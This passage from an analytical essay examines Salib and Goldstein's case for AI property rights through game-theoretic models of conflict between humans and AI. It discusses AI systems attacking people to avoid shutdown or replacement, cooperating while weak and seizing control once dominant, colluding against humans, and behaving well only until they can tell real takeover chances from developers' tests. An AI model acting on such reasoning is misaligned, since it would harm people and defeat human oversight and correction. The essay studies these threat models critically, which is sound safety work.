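This game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Salib and Goldstein think current law puts the two sides in this position. AI companies own their systems, and a company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it replaces the first. An AI can't achieve its goals once the company has switched it off, so it has reason to resist. Since the police and the army would take the company's side, the AI also has reason to disable them. Each side would want its attack to be final, because a survivor could recover and strike back.

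The result depends on how much a surprise attack is worth, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation better. Suppose the AI needs people to run its power stations, so defeating them is worth only 2,500 to it. It would prefer peace as long as humans were peaceful. But if humans could still get 5,000 by attacking, they would attack whatever the AI did, and the AI would have to attack too. For peace to be possible in a single round, a surprise attack must be worth less than 3,000 to both sides.

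The two sides can't rule out an attack by signing a contract not to attack. Courts enforce ordinary contracts, but if the AI broke this one and won, there would be no working courts left and possibly nobody to bring a case.

A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably help either. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them, but the law forced them to leave it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise get. The AI would obey, because rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that no division works if the total is 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would also give up part of their gains for as long as they obeyed the law, so the AI has reason to doubt that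 they will.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that make both sides better off. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. In their model, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, which is another prisoner's dilemma. If the seller can sue, each side gets 2 when one of them cheats, so neither gains by cheating. Courts can enforce this kind of contract because they still exist after someone breaks it.

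A single trade is worth far less than an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would do best to keep trading.

The comparison of trade with attack leaves out the value of peace, which makes the case for trade look weaker than it is. In the single-round game, each side gets 3,000 by pursuing its own goals undisturbed. If the traders also get this 3,000, they need only 667 trades to gain more than they would by attacking.

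### Discounting the future

The calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. This is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ, trade is worth at most 3/(1 − δ) however long it lasts, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

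| δ per round | Most that trade can be worth | Rounds before trade overtakes an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.99 | 300 | never |

Adding the 3,000 for peace lowers the threshold to 0.9985, which is still very high.

How patient the two sides must be depends on the length of a round, which the model doesn't specify. If they trade once a day, a δ of 0.9994 per trade means valuing next year's payoffs at about 80 per cent of this year's, and many people and companies are more patient than that. The figure rises to about 97 per cent if they trade once a week and 99.94 per cent if they trade once a year.

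Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements, so they could reasonably choose a short round. But if each trade is tiny, everything an attacker could seize is probably worth far more than 1,667 trades. The important comparison is between a year's gains from trade and the value of a successful attack, and the model includes no estimate of either.

### What the winner goes on receiving

A more serious problem is that the attacker gets its 5,000 only once, whereas a trader gets 3 in every round. An AI that seized the world's mines, power stations and computers would go on using them. Suppose they yield y a round to the winner and the fight costs it c at the start. If victory is certain, attacking pays when

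y − 3 > c(1 − δ).

This is a version of the strong farmer's condition. The property an attacker already owns doesn't matter, because the attacker keeps that property whether it trades or attacks and wins.

As an illustration, take a yield of 4 a round and a cost of 1,000:

| δ per round | Trade for ever | Attack, with one payment of 5,000 | Attack, with 4 a round after a cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
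| 0.99 | 300 | 5,000 | −600 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 39,000 |

A more patient AI is more likely to trade if a successful attack brings a single gain, but more likely to attack if it brings a continuing yield. If the yield were only 2 a round, trade would be better at every discount factor δ. The choice for a patient AI that is sure to win therefore depends on whether it can get more by trading with people or by using their resources without them.

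The seized resources wouldn't have to be very productive to bring in as much as trade does. If the attacker's 5,000 is the value of what it seizes, a return of 0.06 per cent a round would bring in 3, the same as trade. With one trade a week, that return is about 3 per cent a year.

The chance of losing makes peace more attractive. This is an advantage of the proposal to give AI systems property, because an AI with property risks more by attacking. Suppose an AI owns nothing, and trade brings it 3 a round while victory would bring 4. If it is very patient, it needs to win more than 75 per cent of the time for an attack to be worthwhile. Now suppose it also owns resources that yield another 10 a round, which it would lose if it were beaten. Peace is then worth 13 a round and victory 14, so it needs to win more than about 93 per cent of the time. But property doesn't restrain an AI that is certain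 to win, and an AI could also spend its wealth on improving its chances.

### What an attacker has already earned

Another assumption favours peace. If a player attacks, its total becomes the figure in the matrix, whatever it earned by trading beforehand. After 1,667 trades, an attack would lower its total from 5,001 to 5,000. In reality, an AI that attacked after years of using the computing power it bought would keep the results, and people would keep the years of life that a vaccine had already given them.

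The assumption makes a large difference in the example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, a game of three rounds. A side gets 4 for a round of cooperation, 10 for attacking a peaceful opponent, and 2 if both attack. Cooperating in all three rounds brings each side 12. Attacking, even in the last round, would reduce a side's total to 10, so neither side attacks.

If an attacker kept what it had already earned, attacking in the third round would give it 8 + 10 = 18 instead of 12. Attacking in that round would be best whatever the other side did, so by backward induction both would attack in the first round and end up with 2 each. Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere that cooperation requires a game without a fixed number of rounds, which is the usual result. Their three-round game allows cooperation only because an attacker forfeits its earlier gains.

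Letting attackers keep their gains does less harm if the game has no fixed end. In every round, each side then compares the value of future trade with the value of attacking now, and past trades don't affect that comparison. For trade to continue, δ must be above 0.9994 no matter how many trades have already taken place.

Trade may also increase the value of an attack. Salib and Goldstein expect it to make both sides enormously richer, but an attacker in their model never gets more than 5,000. If either side saves part of its new wealth, the other has more to take.

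### If each side fears the other

Even where trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein point out. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking as well and nothing by trading. If trade is worth T in total and the other side attacks at the start with probability q, trading is better only if

q < (T − 5,000)/(T − 4,000).

When T is 30,000, a side should trade unless it thinks the other side is more than 96 per cent likely to attack. That threshold falls to 50 per cent when T is 6,000 and to 9 per cent when T is 5,100. Salib and Goldstein are therefore right that very large gains from trade would make cooperation safer as well as more profitable, but only if trade is worth considerably more than an attack.

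The perceived risk of a later attack also adds up over many rounds. If neither side discounts the future, a perceived risk of about 0.06 per cent a round is enough to make attacking first the better choice. With one trade a day, that is about a 20 per cent chance of an attack within a year.

Salib and Goldstein think law can help each side learn what the other intends. They suggest granting AIs rights early, while people could still take everything a weak AI produces. Giving up part of those proceeds would be a costly signal, more convincing than a promise. The weak AI can't send an equally convincing signal in return. It would lose a fight, so people can infer little from its keeping its contracts about what it would do once it could win.

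There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence about parties that expect to go on living side by side, but weaker evidence about a party that could remove the other for good. Among the states Fazal studied, commercial treaties did not protect the weak ones from empires.

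### More than two parties

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. They defend treating AI systems as one player by suggesting that the first AI with human-level abilities might have millions of copies with the same goals, and that its arrival might discourage investment in other AIs. Treating humans as one player is harder to defend, because part of their argument depends on people having different interests. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit, while everyone else bears most of the risk that the AI will retaliate.

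Suppose a company gains 200 by replacing its AI, and people would lose 5,000 in total if the AI retaliated, with the company bearing 1 per cent of that loss. Even if retaliation is certain, the company gains 150, while people as a whole lose 4,800. These numbers, like the others about several parties below, are illustrative. So even if humanity does better by trading, someone has to stop individual companies from attacking, which is a good reason to rely on law. A company is also unlikely to grant an AI rights voluntarily, because the company would lose ownership of the AI's work while customers everywhere shared the benefits.

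Legislatures could also take an AI's savings through taxes without anyone attacking it, a choice the model leaves out. Salib and Goldstein answer that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because a country that did so would lose their business. The fear of losing business protects an AI only while people expect to need its future work more than they want its savings.

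Having several AI systems could help people or harm them. Suppose an AI gains 3 a round from trading with people and 3 from each of two other AI systems. Seizing people's resources would bring it 8 a round but end its trade with them, leaving it 5 better off. If the other two systems also stopped trading with it, it would lose another 6 and be 1 worse off than before. But those two would also lose by refusing to trade, so they would need some reason to care what happened to the people.

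People might be safe from AI systems if they still had some power of their own. In the coalition model, when three parties have powers of 3, 4 and 5, no two of them dare to eliminate the third. People with a power of 3 would therefore be safe from two AI systems with powers of 4 and 5. But if both AI systems had a power of 5, they could eliminate the people together and then coexist. A second AI as strong as the first may therefore be more dangerous to people than a slightly weaker one.

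### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade can protect people only if they have something the AI wants. At first, people own nearly all the computers, energy and land, but they can sell these only once. Salib and Goldstein therefore accept that lasting peace depends on human work still having some value to the AI.

They think people may remain better than AI systems at some tasks for longer than many expect. Human hands may be better than robots for delicate work, for example, and some kinds of training data may be hard to obtain. Even if AI systems eventually do everything better, comparative advantage could still make trade worthwhile. In one of their examples, Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty anyway, because doing the work herself would cost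 her $500 in lost earnings.

Salib and Goldstein apply this to an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It might be better than any person at maintaining its servers, but every hour of computing it uses to control robots is an hour it can't use to find primes. It may therefore do better to hire people and give them in return something it can produce with little computing, such as vaccine designs. This trade could continue however capable the AI became, because there are infinitely many primes.

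They go on to argue that a more powerful AI generally gains more from such trade, because its time is worth more. But this depends on which of its abilities improve. If Alice becomes ten times faster at both her own work and tax returns, she earns $10,000 an hour and needs three minutes for her return, so doing it herself still costs $500. If she becomes ten times faster only at tax returns, doing it herself costs $50, and she no longer hires Betty. People would keep their work only if AI systems improved at the work those systems value most by at least as much as they improved at the jobs people do for them.

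Another difficulty is that people need food, heat and light, which all take energy. Suppose a day of human maintenance work saves an AI one hour of chip time, and keeping the worker alive takes 10 kilowatt-hours a day. If the AI has more electricity than its chips can use, it gains the hour and gives up almost nothing. But if some of its chips are idle for lack of power, and each uses 1 kilowatt-hour an hour, the same electricity would give it ten hours of chip time instead of one. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

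One hope is that a powerful AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips, which people don't need to live. But it could also build more chips. That would require factories, mines and power stations, which take up land and energy, so a shortage of chips may turn back into a shortage of things that people use. Nobody can say which resource would be scarcest for such an AI decades from now, so it seems risky to assume that people can do without it.

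Even if people remain useful, comparative advantage only shows that trading with them is better than having nothing to do with them. Hiring Betty saves Alice $200, but Alice might gain more by taking Betty's office. An AI might value human work at 3 a round but get 4 a round from taking the land and power that people use. It might also force the people it defeats to work, and so get both the work and the resources.

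### When an AI grows too strong to need peace

Trade could turn a moderate-power AI into a high-power one, because an AI with money can buy weapons, political influence and the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein recognise that such an AI might cooperate while it was growing and attack once it could win easily. People would then be sure to lose, whereas they might have won an earlier fight.

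They nevertheless think that rights would do more good than harm. In their model, a moderate-power AI without rights attacks almost at once, so rights can at worst delay the conflict. This argument depends on the claim that the two sides would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma. If peace was possible without rights, granting them could create a new danger.

People might also foresee the change in power and attack first. Suppose they expect the AI to become unbeatable after n more trades and then take everything. Trading until then is worth at most 3n to them, so a surprise attack worth 5,000 is better if n is less than 1,667. With one trade a day, they would attack if they expected the AI to become unbeatable within about four and a half years. Salib and Goldstein say that rights that benefit both sides avoid the usual danger of a declining power attacking a rising one. Such rights avoid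 it only if people gain more from trading before the change than from attacking, or if something prevents the change.

For this reason they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Courts would set fines according to how much a breach helped the AI to escape control, even if the breach had harmed nobody yet. These fines could deter an AI that has property and still has to fear the courts, but an AI strong enough to ignore the courts won't pay them.

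People could also make sure that the AI would still lose a lot in a war. In another of their examples, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so both do better by settling, as the farmers could. Even if the AI were certain to win, war would leave it with only 80 per cent, so it would do better to let people keep, say, a tenth of everything and take the other 90 per cent. People could try to keep war this destructive with a system that would wreck the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover, as long as the AI couldn't disable the system first.

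Salib and Goldstein accept that none of this would restrain an AI that had no use for human work and could win with trivial losses before anyone could destroy what it wanted. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to meet both conditions. But an AI that was certain to win might attack well before human work became useless to it, if it could gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them.

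## What might still restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage

The case that an AI certain of victory would have no reason to respect anyone's property has five steps:

1. People, animals and states respect one another's property because contests recur, so whoever takes something today pays for it in later dealings.
2. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage can win a contest after which nobody else can ever resist, retaliate or compete.
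3. Such an agent would therefore pay nothing later for taking what others hold.
4. It would gain something by taking it.
5. So an agent with a decisive strategic advantage has no incentive to respect property.

A farmer may refrain from robbing his neighbour because he fears later punishment, because the neighbour could fight back, or because he thinks robbery is wrong. A large enough advantage removes the first two reasons but not the third. The conclusion therefore applies only to an agent that respects property for what it gains by doing so. Even that agent may hold back if it doubts its own strength, still has to live with other powerful agents, or wants little that others own.

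Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks whether one project could get so far ahead of its rivals in developing AI that it could take control of the world. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, the advantage depends on the agent's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

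Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. If the leader uses it, the result could be what he calls a singleton, a single agency able to solve every major coordination problem in the world. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. The five steps also apply to a government or company that controls a sufficiently powerful AI, but the people in a government or company may disagree about what to do.

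### Doubt about winning

Suppose an AI expects to end up with 95 per cent of everything by peaceful means. A war would destroy 1 per cent of everything, and the loser would get nothing. If the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning, attacking is worth 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent of everything, so it keeps the peace. If it has a 99 per cent chance, attacking is worth about 98 per cent, so it attacks. It breaks even at about 96 per cent. (This ignores any one-off cost of fighting, and the numbers here and below are only illustrations.)

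An AI that expects to get half of everything in peace does better by fighting once its chance of winning exceeds 50.5 per cent. Doubt about winning therefore restrains an AI much more if it is already doing well in peace.

An AI could have many reasons to doubt that it would succeed in taking over. People might have weapons or means of sabotage that it doesn't know about, or another AI might be stronger than it looks. An apparent opportunity to take over might be a test its developers have set up.

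People can't easily use these doubts to deter an AI. Clifton explains in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a side may be unable to prove its strength without revealing a weakness or a secret technology. If people showed an AI how they would wreck the world's chip factories after a takeover, they would also show it what to disable first. Uncertainty can also cause wars, since one side may attack in the hope that the other will give in without much of a fight.

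Doubt about winning may only delay an attack. If the AI's chance of winning will rise from 95 to 99 per cent in a few years, it loses little by keeping the peace until then. That gives people time to improve their position. But if the AI expects rivals to catch up, or expects its developers to replace it with a newer model, it may attack sooner and at worse odds.

### Property as a convention among AI systems

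Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks AI systems would have reason to respect human property even if people no longer did any useful work. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, who rely on AI systems wanting to buy human labour, Assadi relies on AI systems' dealings with one another. He sees secure property as a convention that many agents coordinate on, so robbing one class of owners would make all the others less sure of keeping what they have.

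Guive's main example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Guive grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't rob them is that everyone would then wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing, so there would be less to buy, even for the robbers.

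His evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and eliminated private trade. He told Filan (2026), in *48*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The First World War and the civil war must account for part of this. The Bolsheviks also robbed the people who grew the grain and ran the factories, whereas an AI that took land and shares from people who did no work wouldn't directly reduce anyone's output. It would damage the economy only if it frightened the AI systems that did the work.

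Filan doubts that the fear of later losing their own property would restrain AIs from taking other people's. They could distinguish between owners who still produce something and owners who don't, and feel safe as long as they were useful themselves. Guive answers that today's useful AI will also become obsolete but will still own what it has saved, which would put it in the same position as the people it had helped to rob.

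If an AI expects to be weak one day, the more it values the future, the more reason it has to worry about being robbed later and to hold back from robbing people now. Suppose an AI owns property worth 10, would gain 1 as its share from joining a robbery of what people own, and expects to be obsolete in 20 years. If it values each year at 97 per cent of the one before, keeping its property in 20 years' time is worth 5.4 to it now. It should then refuse to join if joining would raise its chance of being robbed later by more than about 18 percentage points. If it values each year at only 90 per cent of the one before, it should refuse only if the added risk is above about 82 points.

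An AI that expected upgrades to keep it useful forever would have less to fear. Guive asks why people couldn't have upgrades too. Filan thinks AI systems would be easier to upgrade because their makers could design them for it, whereas evolution did not design the human brain to be upgraded.

Even AI systems that never expect to become obsolete may need the work of systems that do expect it. Filan imagines an economy in which the most capable AI systems do 60 per cent of the work, weaker ones do 40 per cent and people do none. Guive suggests that if humans were robbed, the weaker systems might hold a general strike, or at least demand higher wages.

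Suppose the strongest AI systems pay the weaker ones 40 a year and could gain another 5 a year by seizing human property. If the weaker systems respond by demanding 10 per cent more pay, the seizure costs the strongest 4 a year and is still worthwhile, but at 15 per cent it costs 6 and isn't. If human property yields 20 a year, pay would have to rise by more than half to make seizing it unprofitable. People who had grown rich from AI would therefore be harder to protect this way.

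The strongest AI systems could also attack the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers, a temptation that human conquerors don't have. Guive replies that the weaker systems might destroy their own computers first. He also expects small models to remain better suited to simple, repetitive work, so a conqueror would have to replace them. Neither he nor Filan claims to know how hard it will be to protect computers from sabotage.

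Having many AI systems also makes it more likely that at least one will try to rob people. Filan worries that each might have, say, a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, and that one robbery would weaken the others' reasons to refrain. With 200 independent AI systems, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent. Guive hopes the AI systems would police one another to protect the property system. As in the coalition models, this could work only while the others were collectively stronger than the robber.

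### Rules that leave people out

Guive accepts that his argument fails if AI systems could gain more than they would lose by switching to another rule. He considers rules that would give property rights only to AI systems, only to agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only to a single superintelligence.

He sees no particular reason for AI systems to unite against people. Most natural ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and groups that include both AI systems and people might oppose other mixed groups. He thinks that denying AI systems rights would make the division between AI systems and people more obvious, much as slavery gave slaves a reason to unite against free people.

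The most direct reply is *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that two AI systems could agree to leave each other's property alone without agreeing that people own most of the Earth. If one of them robbed people, the other needn't regard it as a thief, just as nobody distrusts a farmer for taking eggs from his hens.

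Guive's argument depends on what other AI systems would infer from a robbery. This is a serious problem because a rule that protects only AI systems could be as stable as one that protects everyone, and those who benefit from the narrower rule would have no selfish reason to prefer the wider one. European empires kept a similar rule for a century, taking land from Africans and Asians but not colonies from one another.

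Guive argues that people and AI systems would start out under the same law and work together for years, so AI systems would inherit the existing property rules and would have to coordinate to change them. He compares people to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who couldn't understand how Amazon runs its business but whom Amazon doesn't rob. But Amazon has to obey courts and police that are stronger than it is, which weakens the comparison. AI systems that controlled the police would not have that reason to leave the man alone.

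People's treatment of animals suggests how a much more capable group might behave. Guive, following the researcher Katja Grace, argues that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that the two can't communicate. If they could, people might trade with ants to get the insides of pipes cleaned. AI systems can talk to people, so he thinks trade would remain possible. Filan replies that the most valuable dealings between advanced AI systems may involve ideas that people can't grasp.

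Filan also points out that if people feared setting a bad precedent for AI, they ought to stop killing pigs, but most haven't. Guive says that most people have never thought about the connection, whereas every AI will know that more capable ones may follow. He adds that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again for this reason. Filan's impression is that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. If Filan is right, even people who understand the argument about precedent often don't act on it.

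A rule that protected only the AI systems best at coordinating would require them to trust one another. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, they might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. People couldn't take part safely because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

Guive doubts this would remove every obstacle. Neural networks, the software behind current AI, are hard to interpret even from the inside, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Clifton likewise thinks early AI systems may be able to start destructive wars before they can verify one another's intentions. During a race for power, they may also not be able to spare the time to make themselves transparent.

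These difficulties don't necessarily make people safer. AI systems that can't trust one another may go to war, and people's property would be at risk in the fighting. They also don't need perfect trust to rob people together, since human conquerors have often cooperated with much less.

Guive concedes that if a single superintelligence quickly became able to defeat everyone and supply all its own needs, it would have no instrumental reason not to steal everything. It would have no other agents to reassure and no economy to preserve, so respecting property would not serve its other goals. His argument is therefore about a world in which no single agent has a decisive strategic advantage.

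### Whether one actor could get that far ahead

Much then depends on how likely a decisive lead is. Bostrom shows how a fairly small lead could become decisive if progress speeds up. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and another three months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would have a superintelligence while its nearest rival's AI was still three months away from driving most of its own improvement.

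Guive thinks this kind of acceleration is possible but unlikely. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. AI systems that do their own research improve faster and faster if r is above 1, while progress slows if it is below 1. He puts the probability that r has been above 1 in recent AI research at perhaps 50 per cent, although the estimates of r are very noisy and the most reliable one, from a chess program, is also the lowest.

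Recent progress has also depended on more chips and more data, and AI systems couldn't expand either quickly enough during a sudden burst of improvement. Guive therefore puts the chance of such a burst at 5 to 10 per cent. Early in 2026 he told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery would also be about 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems had property rights, and maybe twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of the remaining risk to a single AI pulling far ahead.

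*If Anyone Builds It* argues that it's hard to say whether one AI will dominate. A breakthrough might give one AI control of the world, but several AIs might also merge or build a common successor. A single dominant agent could then emerge without any explosion, so Guive's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent does not cover the whole risk.

In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of this part of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a decisive lead would need a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 per cent if AI research became far more valuable than anything else, but he thought this unlikely. If a company came to dominate the economy, he thought others were more likely to seize its assets by force than to be robbed by it. But other countries could do this only if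 they noticed the danger in time.

A company that planned to take over would also need the cooperation of its own staff. A commenter on *On owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes that a chief executive who wanted the company's AI to serve him alone would have to replace the researchers responsible for its values with equally skilled people who were loyal to him. They would then have to spend months changing the company's models without anyone alerting the government, and the company would still need a decisive lead over every other company and country combined.

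Another commenter replies that the company as a whole might find it easier to turn its AI against everyone outside it. Staff who expect a share of the proceeds have less reason to object, so their cooperation may protect only their own property. Even this protection could disappear once AI systems do the staff's work. Bostrom notes that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe, and a ruler whose soldiers and engineers were all AI systems would have much the same advantage.

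### An agent that doesn't want much

A dominant AI might leave people alone because it could get what it wanted elsewhere. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to people.

But the AI would still need some reason, however slight, to accept even a small loss. The loss would also be much larger at first, because until the AI can build in space, nearly everything it can use is on Earth, and much of that belongs to somebody.

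An AI would give up less by sparing people's lives than by sparing their property because, as Guive remarked to Filan, most of the matter that people control isn't in their bodies. An AI that was only slightly reluctant to harm people might therefore feed and house them but take their land, factories and power stations.

Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, and AI systems might value resources in the same way. Suppose an AI values its resources in proportion to the square root of their amount. If peace would give it half of everything, and war would destroy 1 per cent and leave the rest to the winner, it needs a 71 per cent chance of winning to attack, compared with 50.5 per cent if it valued every unit equally. But if it is certain to win, it still attacks, because it wants more. Only an AI that has no use for more resources would lose that motive.

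Bostrom thinks AI systems may be less cautious than people, who would rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Clifton adds that an AI might be risk-seeking, which would make it more willing to risk losses in a war.

A limited goal does not guarantee limited demands either. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. It could never be certain that it had succeeded, so it might use enormous resources to check its count. An AI might also take people's property to protect itself. Filan thinks an early AI's main reason for killing people would probably be that they might stop it or build a rival. For the same reason, an AI could leave people their farms and houses but take every factory that could make advanced chips.

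### Hobbes's Foole and Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Philosophers have long asked whether a selfish person has reason to keep his agreements when he could gain by breaking them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes has a character called the Foole argue that breaking them, though unjust, is sometimes reasonable because everyone should do what benefits himself.

Hobbes replies first that a man who does something likely to destroy him acts unreasonably, even if luck saves him. His second reply is that nobody can survive by his own strength where there is no government, so everyone needs allies. A man who says it is reasonable to deceive his allies can't expect any group to accept him. If a group does accept him, it does so by mistake, and he can't count on others to keep making that mistake.

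Hobbes argues that a rebel who hopes to seize the throne will probably fail, and that if he succeeds, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. This is similar to Guive's argument that an AI that robs people sets a precedent for others to rob it.

Both replies assume that people are roughly equal in power. Hobbes thinks the weakest man can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. Neither would threaten an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. In explaining God's right to rule, Hobbes says that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to govern everyone as he saw fit.

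Hobbes replies to the Foole that someone who openly defends breaking agreements for gain can remain in society only through other people's mistakes, which he cannot count on. This argument may still give an AI a reason for restraint while it is growing stronger but needs people to build its chips and run its power stations. Until it can do without them, it has to avoid openly taking the Foole's view. People can protect themselves only if they recognise its intentions before then, and an AI may be able to count on their mistakes more safely than the Foole could.

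David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) makes the argument more exact. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with people it expects to keep theirs, as long as cooperation leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever that benefits it. Gauthier argues that it's rational to be a constrained maximiser if people can judge one another's dispositions well enough.

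Suppose half the farmers in a large valley are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. Two constrained farmers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, and then each gets 3. A straightforward farmer deceives a constrained one 20 per cent of the time, getting 5 and leaving the victim nothing. In all other meetings both sides raid and get 1. The constrained farmers average 1.7 and the straightforward ones 1.4. But if deception works 40 per cent of the time, the constrained farmers average 1.6 and the straightforward ones 1.8, so it's better to be a straightforward maximiser.

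Gauthier's argument doesn't protect people from a party that does better without cooperation. A strong farmer who gets 4 a year from fighting and 3 from mutual respect has no reason to cooperate, even if he is a constrained maximiser. Gauthier accepts that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out those who can't contribute to it, including animals.

An agreement made earlier might still bind an AI. Gauthier holds that an agent that was right to adopt a disposition is also right to act on it later, even when it would gain more by breaking an agreement. An AI that needed human partners could benefit from becoming disposed to keep its promises even after it stopped needing those partners. But people would reward this disposition only if they could tell how the AI would behave with power it had never had. Many philosophers also think a rational agent should abandon a disposition once it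 stops being useful, and an AI might be able to do so by rewriting itself.

### Caring about what others have

An AI that values people's security in their property would leave that property alone even if it were certain to win a contest over it, because its restraint doesn't depend on self-interest or on its chances of winning.

Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* distinguishes how an AI values an outcome from how it values the actions needed to reach it. An AI might want to control everything but be unwilling to kill or steal. Suppose it values control at 5 and the violence needed to seize control at -8. It then refrains even if it is certain to succeed. But if it can get the same control through persuasion and legal tricks, which it values at only -2, it goes ahead. An AI's objection to violence therefore doesn't protect owners from losing their property by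 nonviolent means.

Concern for people may not protect their property either. Hume thought people should treat powerless creatures gently, but that such creatures had no right to what they held. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* points out that an AI that cares about everyone's interests might redistribute all wealth. He thinks property is more likely to survive if AI systems instead follow their makers' published instructions, which would probably tell them to obey the law. Another commenter replies that current models cheat on programming tasks despite such instructions, so models may also ignore them when they could take control.

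Guive is fairly optimistic about giving the first powerful AI systems good values, and thinks property rights would help. If an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by making an AI that wanted to repay them. Filan objects that companies already have a strong reason to avoid building an AI that might revolt. Guive answers that most of the harm from a revolt would fall on people outside the company.

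He expects values to drift as later generations of AI replace the first, and hopes that the property system will protect people instead by that point. That could work if many AI systems still depend on one another, but if one has become strong enough to do without the rest, people depend entirely on whatever values it has by then.

Training could also give an AI values that make it more dangerous. Clifton warns that rewarding AI systems for beating their opponents, instead of for doing well in absolute terms, could favour spite, and a spiteful AI might take property it had no use for.

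An AI that cares about others' property and one that respects it only for gain may behave identically for years, because robbery would be a mistake for both. Their behaviour should differ once they believe they can safely take everything. Developers could stage such an opportunity, but a capable AI might suspect a test and behave well for that reason alone. The same suspicion could restrain it when the opportunity was real, until it found a way to tell real opportunities from tests.
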